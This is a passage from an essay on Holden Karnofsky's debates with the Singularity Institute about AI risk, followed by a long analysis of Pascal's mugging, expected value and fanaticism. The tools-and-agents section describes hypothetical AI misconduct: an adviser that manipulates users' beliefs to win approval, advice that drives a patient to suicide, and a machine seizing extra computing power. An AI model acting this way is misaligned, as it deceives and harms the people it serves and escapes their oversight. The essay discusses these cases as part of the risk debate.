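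Karnofsky first criticized the institute's remedy. Its researchers hoped to develop a theory for giving a machine a "Friendly" goal, one that matches humane values. He asked readers to suppose that they had succeeded, believed their argument was airtight, and had it checked by 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if someone then switched the machine on, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and adjust them. The programmers might have formalized the wrong values, or the machine might have a flawed picture of the world that became apparent only after it had changed a great deal.

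Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, agreed that the task was extremely hard and noted that the institute had spent much of its effort telling people so. He argued that the difficulty of Friendliness theory is no reason to reject it if it reduces the danger even a little and no one can offer a safer plan. Yudkowsky denied ever thinking that a proof would guarantee safety. He argued that people had a chance only if they could prove that the machine's goals would survive its own rewriting. He also asked how Karnofsky could know in advance, with 90% confidence, that the best people would miss something, given that human values are complicated but not infinitely so.

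Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. But step 5 of the argument also relies on the observation that people need a chance to learn from their mistakes. Someone who accepts his objection should be less impressed by the institute's plan and at least as worried about superintelligence as before.

### Tools and agents

Karnofsky thought it would be safer to build a machine that only gives advice. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. It does not drive the car, and it has no goal that it could further by tricking the driver. He called such a program a tool and contrasted it with an agent. Both calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. A tool then displays the result in a form that people can understand, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers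 can separate these two steps in nearly all existing software, so he thought they could also separate them in a superhuman machine. People could then ask the tool how to build a safe agent, and its answer would make the institute's earlier theory unnecessary.

Karnofsky was also forecasting how AGI would work. Because practically all software could run as a tool, he thought tools "ought to be our default picture." He had told Tallinn that people do not connect a program to something that acts until they are very confident that doing so is safe.

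Yudkowsky first disputed the claim about safety. He argued that a superhuman planner could not examine every possible action, so its proposals would depend on how it searched, and users often could not check them. If it proposed a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, nobody could tell by looking whether the protein would work. Programmers might then require the machine to give explanations that people find convincing, but this would reward it for influencing what people believe. He borrowed an example from a reader of the site, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that death is certain and near, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

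Tallinn had raised a different worry, that a machine facing a very hard question might seize more computing power to answer it. Karnofsky replied that a program that only calculates and reports would never do this. That was true of the program he described, but it was less clear that such a program could reach superhuman ability without the freedom to experiment or improve itself.

Yudkowsky also rejected the forecast, because most software acts without human approval. Computers reallocate their own memory, cars adjust their own stability control, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. People notice the programs that need their approval and forget the rest. Approval takes time and labor, so programmers leave it out when they can. Muehlhauser added that if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent. A year earlier, Tallinn had made the most specific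 prediction, that anyone with a good enough tool could turn it into an agent by adding a simple loop that repeatedly asked it for the best action and carried out the answer.

Another reader of Karnofsky's post thought he had drawn the line between safe and dangerous machines in the wrong place. A self-driving car is an agent, since it takes passengers where they ask without further instructions, but it is not much of a threat. The reader thought danger depends on how wide a range of things a machine can do, whether people judge its results, and whether other actors can check it. This is probably a better guide than Karnofsky's distinction, though it is harder to turn into a rule for programmers.

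### How many things must go right

Karnofsky also argued that the institute's work would matter only in a very specific future. AGI would have to arrive suddenly, before narrower programs had transformed the world or given people much better ways of studying the problem, and making an AI intelligent would have to be a separate engineering problem from making it behave well. He noted that programmers seemed to judge Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give, so making it more intelligent and making it more useful were the same task. He thought there was a greater than 90% chance that the concept of Friendliness would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

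Karnofsky gave the theory less than a 10% chance of mattering, and a machine built with it less than a 10% chance of turning out well. Together, these estimates imply less than a 1% chance that the theory would be both relevant and successful. Some supporters replied that the stakes justified a donation even at tiny odds. Karnofsky and the institute's leaders both rejected this argument, which he considered a case of Pascal's mugging, where a barely credible claim about enormous stakes seems to compel action.

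Muehlhauser replied that the case for the institute did not require a sudden jump. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks but would not necessarily do what people wanted, and that research should start right away because it could improve the odds. The institute wanted specialists who would study whichever designs looked likely. He added that the change could be fast even without self-improvement. If powerful hardware was already widespread when someone wrote the right program, people could go from one such machine to ten billion as fast as they could copy software.

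This version of the argument is more likely to be true because it relies on fewer assumptions. It gives somebody a reason to study AI safety, but it is little evidence that one small institute would do that work well. Karnofsky drew that conclusion in his response, writing that a broader mission is harder to check and therefore requires more confidence in the people.

Karnofsky and Tallinn had also failed to settle their debate by counting assumptions. Tallinn put the chance that the first AGI would be a harmless adviser that nobody used to build anything else at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky thought the institute's work depended on a similarly unlikely series of events. He conceded that anyone can rephrase any prediction as a long list of conditions, so a long list proves little until someone estimates the probability of each one.

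### The judgment of the organization

Karnofsky judged the institute's competence separately from its arguments. The institute had few impressive endorsements, and even Peter Thiel, its best-known donor, seemed to disagree with its specific views. Its staff claimed unusual rationality without the achievements he would expect from it. They spent much of their time attracting supporters instead of doing the research they called urgent, and the institute had lost $118,000 to theft in 2009. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a fund and wait for a better organization.

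Muehlhauser conceded that the institute had often been badly run, and described reforms already under way. He said it had not tried hard to collect endorsements and had concentrated instead on finding supporters, because a research team would need a few million dollars a year and mathematicians of rare ability. These points could justify GiveWell's refusal by themselves, though they don't affect the probability of an AI catastrophe.

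### The argument from expert silence

An inference about experts held Karnofsky back most, though he explained it fully only after he had abandoned it. He had assumed that the more important a topic is, the more likely a community of experts is to understand it. If AI risk was important, such experts probably existed, and they did not seem to be at the institute. Since they did not endorse the institute's arguments, he concluded that they probably had strong counterarguments and had not bothered to state them. His best guess at those counterarguments was the difference between tools and agents.

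This is usually a good way to reason. Someone who hears that a small group has refuted relativity can assume that physicists know the mistake. But this works because physicists study relativity for a living, and Karnofsky had not established that anyone studied the long-run risks of AI in the same way.

In the February 2011 interview, he granted that he had seen few knockdown answers to the institute's arguments, but suggested that the best-placed people might simply be ignoring them. If they were, their failure to endorse the arguments was as uninformative as their failure to refute them, yet he still counted the lack of endorsements against the arguments.

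The inference was weak, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose he was initially 70% sure that experts had studied the argument and found it poor, and 30% sure that they had never studied it. Suppose also that experts with a strong rebuttal would stay silent half the time, and that experts who had never studied the argument would always stay silent. Hearing no rebuttal should then have lowered his 70% to about 54%. Other figures would also lower the estimate, as long as experts with a good rebuttal sometimes publish it.

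The guess about tools had a similar weakness. Yudkowsky pointed out that I. J. Good, the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, and the leading AI textbook had never proposed tools as the obvious solution. If experts were unworried for that reason, at least one of them would probably have mentioned it.

### Why he changed his mind

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI and machine learning. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's questions, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. He also continued to question the institute's staff. In the transcript *Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), he tells them that he is interested in global catastrophes, and that it would be silly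 to argue over whether to focus on those or on existential risks.

In January 2014 GiveWell began a brief investigation of AI risk. By June Holden Karnofsky suspected that researchers were not acting even though action had a reasonable chance of helping, and he doubted that they had good grounds for confidence.

The biggest change followed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published that year. Karnofsky had skimmed it before its release and thought it made much the same case as the institute, but more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it attracted a lot of favorable attention, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, including those in the Edge discussion. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their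 colleagues. He also saw no researcher make his own argument about tools.

In early 2015, the Future of Life Institute organized a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. After hearing reports from it, Holden Karnofsky concluded that his guess about strong hidden counterarguments was wrong. He did not read the open letter that followed the conference as an endorsement of *Superintelligence*, because its statements were broad.

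He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding the results of its actions. This method might make agents easier and faster to build than tools. Reinforcement learning and deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, also made it hard to see why a program reached its answer. He had earlier considered both problems possible but unlikely.

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained the silence differently, writing that no field could claim to be "the locus of relevant expertise". The risks mixed technical and social questions and did not arise from any problem that a branch of computer science was trying to solve, so nobody had the job of evaluating them.

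### From the review to a priority

GiveWell named AI risk as a priority cause in March 2015, within the Open Philanthropy Project, its effort to find larger and riskier giving opportunities. That August it published what it called a shallow investigation, a review in which staff worked for a limited time and left some questions unanswered. In the same month, it gave $1,186,000 to the organizers of the Puerto Rico conference to fund more research proposals, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Karnofsky worried for a while that the events that had persuaded him had also persuaded everyone else, and that the field no longer needed his money.

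In May 2016, Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI risk would be a major priority that year. His reason was the possibility of "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He gave this at least a 10% chance within 20 years, but said he was very confident only that the chance was at least 1%. He promised senior staff time more than large sums, because he saw few projects ready to fund.

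Karnofsky's position was less dramatic than the institute's, and he expected AI to be good for the world on the whole. Writing for GiveWell's Open Philanthropy Project, he said his rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not highly likely overall, because he expected people to take precautions. He also worried about deliberate misuse. He made the cause a priority because the stakes were extreme, few people were working on it, and some useful research already seemed possible. He therefore changed his mind much more about whether to act than about how likely AI was to escape control.

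In August 2016, Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to the Singularity Institute, by then called MIRI, four years after Karnofsky had refused to recommend it. According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), however, the funder's technical advisers thought the institute's main research program had limited potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research directions.

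### Better evidence or different company?

Karnofsky could have reached his 2015 answer four years earlier. At the start of their call in May 2011, Tallinn told him that AI developers were not necessarily aware of the problem. Karnofsky had some reason to discount this, since Tallinn was a donor to the institute, but he could have checked. In early 2016 he and his colleagues asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation, spoke with 25, and learned that most had not spent much time on the question. A few dozen conversations in 2011 would probably have shown the same thing. Before deferring to experts, an outsider should ask whether they have studied the question, which takes much less work than evaluating the argument.

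The 2016 conversations are weaker evidence that the researchers agreed with him. Most researchers seemed generally supportive of his views, but they were giving first impressions to a potential funder. A few prominent researchers he suspected were highly skeptical declined to talk.

Karnofsky also began to give more weight to the people who had thought longest about AI risk. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and the institute's staff. This corrected an earlier mistake but risked selection bias. People who find an argument weak usually stop thinking about it, so those who have spent ten years on it will mostly be people it convinced.

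Karnofsky addressed the suspicion that he had changed his mind because of his friends, saying that his social circle had played a relatively minor part. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, a former Future of Humanity Institute researcher who had joined the Open Philanthropy Project. Beckstead had argued with him about existential risk in the comments on the 2010 post. But Karnofsky had known and liked this community since 2007, enjoyed its blogs, and attended one of its conferences in 2011, all without accepting its conclusions. For years he thought his liking for its style of argument might be a weakness in himself. Social contact alone does not explain why he changed his mind when he did.

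The reception of *Superintelligence* was Karnofsky's best evidence, because he had strongly expected the opposite and other people could see what happened. But it was evidence that there were no hidden counterarguments, and much weaker evidence that the steps of the argument were true. Researchers who had just encountered the points might still find good objections later. What he learned about reinforcement learning was better evidence about the argument itself, because it concerned how people would build the machines.

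His growing trust in effective altruists was the weakest reason, because it was partly circular. It made him more inclined to believe their arguments about AI, but one of his biggest reasons for trusting them was that they had seen the importance of AI risk early. He acknowledged that his changes of mind had driven one another, and in 2016 he listed an "echo chamber" among his concerns. He also wrote that readers who held his earlier views and were not persuaded might be perfectly reasonable.

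### The tool forecast in 2026

The forecast about tools looked right at first. The first general-purpose AI systems in wide public use were chatbots, which answered questions and mostly left people to act on the answers. Companies then connected the same kinds of models to web browsers, files and other programs, and by late 2026 agents were widely used.

Many of these agents work much as Tallinn described. The model proposes an action, a simple program carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models for this work, as Karnofsky came to expect by 2016. His prediction that people would wait until they were very confident of safety has proved the least accurate. Companies had strong reasons to sell systems that finish a job, and customers often did not want to approve every step, roughly as Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser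 had predicted.

Karnofsky's other doubts have held up better. Developers train large networks on examples and human judgments, rather than writing a formal goal into a machine and proving that the goal will survive when the machine rewrites itself. Much of the training that makes a model more capable also makes it more helpful, as he had suggested with Watson. He was also right that useful AI systems would arrive well before a machine that could do everything, and people now use these systems to study AI safety.

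Now that AI agents are widespread, we can no longer expect advanced AI to be safe because nobody would build the dangerous kind. This doesn't mean agents will cause a catastrophe, since one that books flights or fixes software can still have narrow powers and people checking its work. The reader who raised self-driving cars in 2012 named the conditions that matter, and companies are loosening some of them as they give agents longer tasks and less supervision.

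## Small probabilities and very large stakes

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed about whether the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was closer to 0.4% or 3%. Some people argue that this gap makes no practical difference, because extinction would be so bad that even a tiny chance of preventing it outweighs ordinary good works. They use expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An action with a one in a thousand chance of saving 5,000 people has an expected value of five lives, the same as saving five people for certain.

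Bostrom gave the best-known version in his paper on existential risk as a global priority. He assumed that Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. If each of them lives for about a century, there is room for 10¹⁶ future lives, or ten million billion. Suppose that some effort lowers the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸. Its expected value is

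10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or 100 million, a hundred times the value of saving a million people.

This was his most conservative figure, because it leaves out space travel and minds that run on computers. With those included, he put the possible future at 10⁵² lives or more. He then supposed that this larger figure had only a 1% chance of being right and that an effort lowered the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He valued that effort at 10²⁰ lives, but his own figures multiply to 10³⁰. The error makes his answer ten billion times too small but doesn't affect his conclusion, which suggests that almost any inputs would have led to it.

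Bostrom's moral assumption that a life is equally valuable whenever it occurs, whether or not the person exists yet, matters much more. Someone who counted only the seven billion or so people alive when he wrote would value a 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk at 70 lives. Bostrom offered the priority of existential risk only as a rule of thumb, since there are other moral ends. He also didn't think the total risk was tiny. He reported that people who had examined the question typically put it at 10–20% for this century, and the 10⁻⁸ in his calculation is only the amount by which one effort reduces it.

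A reader put a similar argument to Karnofsky in August 2010, in the comments under GiveWell's post on the Singularity Summit. Karnofsky agreed with it if taken literally, but saw "an enormous gulf" between it and the claim that donors should support existential-risk charities. He was not convinced that any project he had heard of would do more to help humanity survive than everyday good works, because those works also add to people's resources and skills. Another reader asked what would happen if a charity's efforts caused the catastrophe. If a project is as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one, its expected value is zero no matter how large the future is.

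### The mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky had already applied such multiplication to an extreme case. He imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows denote extremely fast growth. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still. Nobody would believe the threat, but multiplying that number by almost any probability still gives an unimaginably large expected death toll, so a person who maximizes expected value should apparently pay.

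Yudkowsky worried more about machines than about donors. One formal version of Occam's razor assigns lower probability to hypotheses whose shortest complete description is longer. But a short description can name an enormous number, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. People dismiss the mugger, but an AI that followed the calculation strictly would not. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, and admitted he had no satisfactory solution. He considered penalizing hypotheses that need vast computation, but that rule would also make it more probable that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop.

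Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue with Blaise Pascal, the mathematician who had argued that believing in God is a good bet. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he asks for Pascal's wallet and offers to repay him the next day with a profit. Pascal sees perhaps a one in a thousand chance of getting back ten times his money, and thinks 2,000 times is much less likely because he doubts that the mugger has that much. The mugger then claims magic powers and asks how likely it is that he would keep a promise, however generous. Pascal answers one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days. The expected gain is 100 days, against the one day he would give up, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

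Pascal arguably goes wrong in his last answer, when he gives a single probability to promises of every size. While the mugger was offering money, Pascal found larger promises harder to believe. Once his probability stopped falling as the promises grew, the mugger only had to name a big enough number to make the offer worth accepting.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

Karnofsky responded with a formula that makes larger claims less credible. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), he wrote that he had met many people who believed charities working to prevent extinction must be the best ones, because "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. He accepted maximizing expected value but objected to acting on a calculation based mostly on guesses without allowing for how rough it is. He argued that someone who can save a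 drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit should not walk past because of a wild guess that the money could save two lives through medical research.

His model for a better method was BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers. It treats each beer as if it already had ten reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. Three five-star reviews raise a beer only to 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 raise one to 4.70. Each rating starts at the average for beers and moves away from it only as evidence accumulates. Statisticians call the starting estimate a prior and this kind of updating Bayesian.

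Charities have no equivalent of a review count, so Karnofsky used two bell curves, with Dario Amodei supplying the mathematics. One curve is the prior, which describes how much good a person expects an action to do before hearing any estimate. Its average is 0, and Karnofsky measured value in its standard deviations, a standard deviation being roughly the typical distance from the average. The other curve describes the error in the estimate. For an estimate of X whose error has a standard deviation of s, the adjusted value is

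X / (s² + 1).

An estimate of 10 with an error of 0.1 becomes 9.9, so a precise estimate counts almost in full. With an error of 1, it becomes 5.

A mugger's claim is a much rougher estimate. Karnofsky supposed that its true value could easily be 0 or 2X, which makes the error as large as the estimate. The adjusted value is then X / (X² + 1). It is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10, and about 0.001 when X is 1,000, so above 1, a larger claim counts for less. By contrast, a donor who allows a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless still values it at 0.0001X. If X is a million, that is 100, compared with a millionth under Karnofsky's formula.

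*Error adjusted expected value* (2011), a post on a philosophy blog, welcomed the analysis, which supported the blogger's suspicion that a guessed chance of some futuristic technology destroying the world should not count the same as a well-established chance of an asteroid strike.

### Where the formula fails

The formula depends heavily on the shape of the prior. A bell curve has thin tails, so it gives almost no probability to values far from the average. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013) points out that a standard bell curve is about 10²² times lower at 10 than at 0. An estimate of X whose error is as large as X favors X over 0 by a factor of only 1.65, however large X is, so it can't outweigh this prior when X is large.

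The same essay uses a thought experiment to show how extreme this prior is. A coin always lands heads if there really is a vast future that people can protect, and is otherwise fair. Dozens of heads in a row would persuade most people that such a future exists, but someone with prior odds of 10²² to one against it would still be doubtful after seventy.

Carl Shulman, who wrote about existential risk, objected that a normal prior conflicts with what has already happened. Vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charity in rich ones. Under a normal prior, a charity has a one in tens of thousands chance of being more than four standard deviations above the mean, and a one in hundreds of billions chance of being more than seven above it. Shulman also argued that anyone who holds this prior must reach the absurd conclusion that humanity is doomed.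 If humanity could have a vast future, some efforts to protect it, such as tracking asteroids, would be immensely cost-effective, which the prior rules out.

Karnofsky had said that the analysis could be extended to lognormal curves, which are bell curves over orders of magnitude and allow a few charities to be hundreds of times better than the typical one. Suppose the typical action is worth 1 and someone claims that another is worth X. The adjusted median is then Xʷ, where w is the prior's variance divided by the sum of the prior's and the claim's variances, all on the logarithmic scale. Because w is between 0 and 1, the adjustment shrinks large claims, often drastically. But Xʷ still grows with X, so a mugger can overcome the adjustment by naming a large enough number.

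The table compares three versions. The lognormal prior has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, a factor of ten. In the last column, the error also widens with the size of the claim, so a claim of six orders of magnitude has an error of six orders of magnitude.

| Claim X | Normal prior, error of X | Lognormal prior, error of one order of magnitude | Lognormal prior, error that widens with X |
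|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 1 million | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 1.5 |
| 1 trillion | 0.000000000001 | 1 million | 1.2 |

Only the direction of change is comparable across columns, because the average action is worth 0 in the normal version and the typical action is worth 1 in the other two. The last column shows that Karnofsky's conclusion can hold without thin tails if estimates become vaguer as fast as they become larger. That is plausible for a stranger's promise, but much less so for a calculation about asteroids.

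The lognormal columns also show medians, but expected value is a mean, which is higher (about 3.8 times higher in the column with a fixed error). Guy Srinivasan, a reader, noticed that the published mathematics seemed to confuse the two. When he redid the calculation, large values were still very hard to get if the error was large enough.

### Objections and answers

Toby Ord, who had written about the chance that an argument is unsound, agreed that people should adjust rough estimates, just as someone who scores 150 on one IQ test will probably score lower on the next. But he thought that neither a normal nor a lognormal curve was right for Pascal's mugging. Karnofsky disliked Ord's formula for doubt, because allowing a 90% chance of error sounds conservative but still leaves a tenth of an enormous number.

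Other readers pointed out that a smooth curve is a poor description of extinction, which either happens or does not. Karnofsky replied that his prior was about how good actions are in expectation, and not directly about how good outcomes could be. *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (Karnofsky 2014) gives the example of a naive investor who makes 100 investments. A few may bring enormous gains even if every one had a negative expected value when the investor chose it. Extraordinary results can therefore be fairly common even if extraordinary opportunities are rare.

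The 2014 paper also has a version of the adjustment that doesn't need a normal prior. Suppose a charity says a donation will save 10⁵⁰ lives, and a donor who can't judge the claim gives it a one-in-a-million chance of being true, for an expected 10⁴⁴ lives saved. If the donor's uncertainty about that figure is spread almost evenly from near zero to 10⁴⁹, the estimate contains almost no information, and the donor should fall back on what donations usually achieve. Karnofsky said he would gladly pay a dollar for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N was, but would not pay a stranger who merely claimed to offer it.

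This argument is better than the 2011 formula, though it depends mostly on a judgment about how vague an estimate is. The critics' strongest point is that ordinary evidence can quickly overcome a low prior. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* gives the example of recognizing a friend in a foreign country. The odds against meeting that particular person may be billions to one, but a good look is enough to be confident it's them.

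The essay also considers a prior with a fatter tail, under which one charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The second kind is a thousand times rarer but does a hundred times as much good, so its rarity outweighs its greater benefit by only a factor of ten. A donor could also rule out most of the million charities at a glance as poor candidates.

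Amodei went further than Karnofsky in one respect. He accepted that maximizing expected value might be the right goal in theory, but thought that writing out the probabilities was often the wrong way to pursue it. He compared this to trying to explain the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle. In 2011 he doubted that he would ever have to choose in practice between a charity for existential risk and one for poverty. Most of the proposed dangers seemed to him too distant and too poorly understood to act on.

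Karnofsky meant to rule out weak arguments that rely on large stakes to make up for missing evidence. His 2014 paper lists the idea that he had ruled out existential-risk charities among the misreadings of his view, and it calls global catastrophic risk a promising cause.

### Voting and the size of the chance

Beckstead had suggested in 2010, also in the comments on the Singularity Summit post, that the comparison with a mugging was misplaced. A voter in some swing states has about a one in 10 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. If the result would significantly affect 10 million people, a few minutes spent voting may be worthwhile, and nobody calls that falling for a mugging. He then imagined an effort with the same chance of lowering existential risk by one percentage point. On average, this reduces the risk by one in a billion, which is worth seven lives even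 if only people already alive count. He found it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could do that much.

He admitted a weakness in the analogy. A voter acts alongside millions of others, while few people were working on existential risk. If that difference matters, the donor may be a victim of Pascal's mugging after all.

Karnofsky answered that he did not object to the probability being small. He would pay to avert a one in a billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the figure. He used "mugging" for a case in which he had no sense of the probability except that it seemed very low. Beckstead replied that people can often name a minimum probability without knowing the exact one. For example, he could not say how likely the copper market was to do really well in 30 years, but he would put the chance at one in a thousand or more. Karnofsky could not comfortably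 name any minimum for the Singularity Institute's chance of success, and agreed that someone who put it above 0.01% should reach a different conclusion.

Beckstead was right about the general point, and the remaining disagreement was about evidence. When Karnofsky refused to recommend the institute in 2012, he no longer argued that he had no idea of its chances, and instead gave upper limits on them as percentages. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends Beckstead's point by noting that people routinely insure against or try to prevent one-in-a-million risks.

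Asteroid tracking is a good test case because its probabilities are fairly well understood. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* assumes that an impact large enough to cause extinction happens about once every 100 million years, a one in a million chance per century. Preventing it would save roughly 10,000 existing lives in expectation. A search that ruled out an imminent impact of that size cost about $100 million, or $10,000 per life, compared with about $1,000 for good aid to poor countries. The search was a worse buy than aid for a donor who counted only living people, but equally good for one who valued humanity's future at ten times the lives of everyone now alive, which is far less than Bostrom's 10¹⁶.

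### What the advocates said

Yudkowsky repeatedly rejected the "any chance at all" argument. He reasoned that if one plan has a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, another should have a larger chance, and money should go to that one. He also thought it was bad reasoning to say that the probability could be as small as anyone liked, because then no evidence could change the conclusion. Karnofsky had made much the same complaint about "non-contingent" arguments in 2010. At MIRI's request, he added a note to his 2014 paper to record that the institute believed it was working on a high-probability risk.

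Critics continued to attack the weaker argument. The journalist Dylan Matthews objected in 2015 that nobody could tell whether a charity cut the odds of doom by 10⁻¹⁷ or by a number with dozens more zeros after the decimal point. His objection is sound, because with 10⁵² lives at stake, a reduction of 10⁻¹⁷ saves 10³⁵ lives in expectation, while a reduction of 10⁻⁶⁰ saves far less than one. In *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), Scott Alexander agreed that the argument was on very shaky philosophical ground, but wrote that the AI risk movement did not depend on it or use it very often. Still, Bostrom's paper contains a version of it, and Karnofsky kept meeting people who believed it.

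*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* makes the same defense more bluntly, pointing out that people worried about AI give figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%, never one in a sextillion. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the case depends on the risk being tiny. It doesn't fully answer Matthews, because even if the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a donor's chance of preventing it may be much smaller.

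Suppose a $10 million program removes one ten-thousandth of the risk of human extinction from AI. On the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, it saves about 3,000 of today's eight billion people in expectation, at roughly $3,300 each. On the AI specialists' estimate of 3%, it saves 24,000, at about $420 each. A donor who counts only living people and can save a life elsewhere for $1,000 would therefore fund the program on the specialists' estimate but not on the superforecasters'. A donor who accepts Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives would fund it on either estimate. Both donors still need to know how much the program reduces the risk, which no survey or tournament measured.

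### What it costs to refuse

Philosophers later asked whether any general rule could protect people from muggers without causing problems in other cases. They use the name fanaticism for the view that implies paying the mugger. It holds that for any modest good a person could have for certain, a tiny chance of some sufficiently enormous good is better.

Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas showed how hard it is to avoid fanaticism. Suppose someone can save ten lives for certain, and then receives a series of offers, each of which multiplies the number of lives by ten and cuts the chance of success by 1% of its current value. Each trade looks excellent, but after 2,000 trades the chance of saving anyone is about one in 500 million. Someone who accepts them all is a fanatic, while someone who stops must hold that saving ten times as many lives isn't worth a very slightly lower chance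 of success. The only alternative is to call every trade an improvement and still prefer the starting point to the end, which means giving up the principle that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A.

One popular way to keep small chances of very large stakes from dominating a decision is to cap value, so that extra lives count for less and less. Suppose a donor values saving N lives at N / (N + 10 billion), which can never exceed 1. Saving ten billion lives is then worth 0.5, and saving 10¹⁶ is worth almost 1. This donor would rather save ten billion people for certain than take a 49% chance of saving a million times as many.

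The ceiling also makes choices depend on people nobody can affect. Suppose the donor learns that a trillion people once lived in a distant galaxy and counts them in the total. The next ten billion lives now add only about 0.0001, while a 49% chance of 10¹⁶ more adds about 0.005, so the donor should switch to the gamble. Hayden Wilkinson, who defended fanaticism in 2022, described a stranger case in which people who reject fanaticism know they would choose the gamble whatever they learned about life in an ancient civilization, yet refuse it as long as they don't know.

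Another rule is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. Someone who followed it would ignore each of ten million independent dangers with a one in 10 million chance of happening, although there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will happen. Under the same rule, every voter in Beckstead's swing states would treat the election as not worth considering.

The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell found that fanaticism also conflicts with the general principles behind the complaints about distant galaxies and ancient civilizations, unless those principles cover only a limited range of possibilities. So these examples don't by themselves prove fanaticism right.

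In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continued Bostrom's dialogue to see whether allowing for one's own mistakes would help. Pascal's friend Arnauld points out that people misjudge tiny probabilities, and that errors that are symmetrical in orders of magnitude produce estimates that are too high on average. The mean of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴, for example, is 3.7 times the middle value. Pascal should therefore plan to lower his estimate for a mugger who seems unusually honest and raise it for one who seems unusually shady, whom he has probably judged too harshly. Because the discount is always finite, a large enough offer would still persuade him. This matches the lognormal column with a fixed error, where the adjustment only increases the offer a mugger has to make.

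Russell distinguished this theoretical puzzle from the practical problem of donors who are honestly trying to estimate how much good a speculative project would do. Nobody increases the promised payoff to offset the donors' low probabilities, so a finite discount can be enough to change their decision.

### If the danger continues

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticized Bostrom's arithmetic. Bostrom valued a tiny reduction in risk as a share of all 10¹⁶ future lives. But humanity would have to survive the next ten million centuries, as well as this one, for all those people to live. If the danger stays high, most of those lives will probably never happen, even if people reduce the risk now.

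If the risk is a constant r per century, a population that survives this century can expect to last about 1/r centuries, counting this one. The table applies this to Bostrom's billion people and his one-time reduction of 10⁻⁸ in this century's risk.

| Risk in each later century | Expected centuries | Expected lives gained |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 50 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| One in a million | 1 million | 10 million |
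| None for a billion years | 10 million | 100 million |

If the risk is 20% per century, the top of the range that Bostrom called typical, his figure of 100 million lives falls to 50 lives. Even removing all of this century's danger would add only the value of one extra century, whatever the level of risk. Pessimism about the future therefore weakens the argument from vast stakes, although most people who make that argument are pessimists.

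The usual reply is that the present is unusually dangerous and the risk will later fall almost to zero, perhaps because people settle other planets or because a safe superintelligence protects them. The reply does not require confidence, since even a 1% chance that later centuries are safe brings the expected gain back to a million lives. Thorstad objects that 1% is a less modest estimate than it sounds. He considers lasting safety not very plausible and thinks people who give it a sizable probability need to give a detailed argument. Karnofsky made a similar complaint in 2014 about donors who feel too uncertain to assign a probability below one in a million, and as a result become certain that a charity is overwhelmingly valuable.

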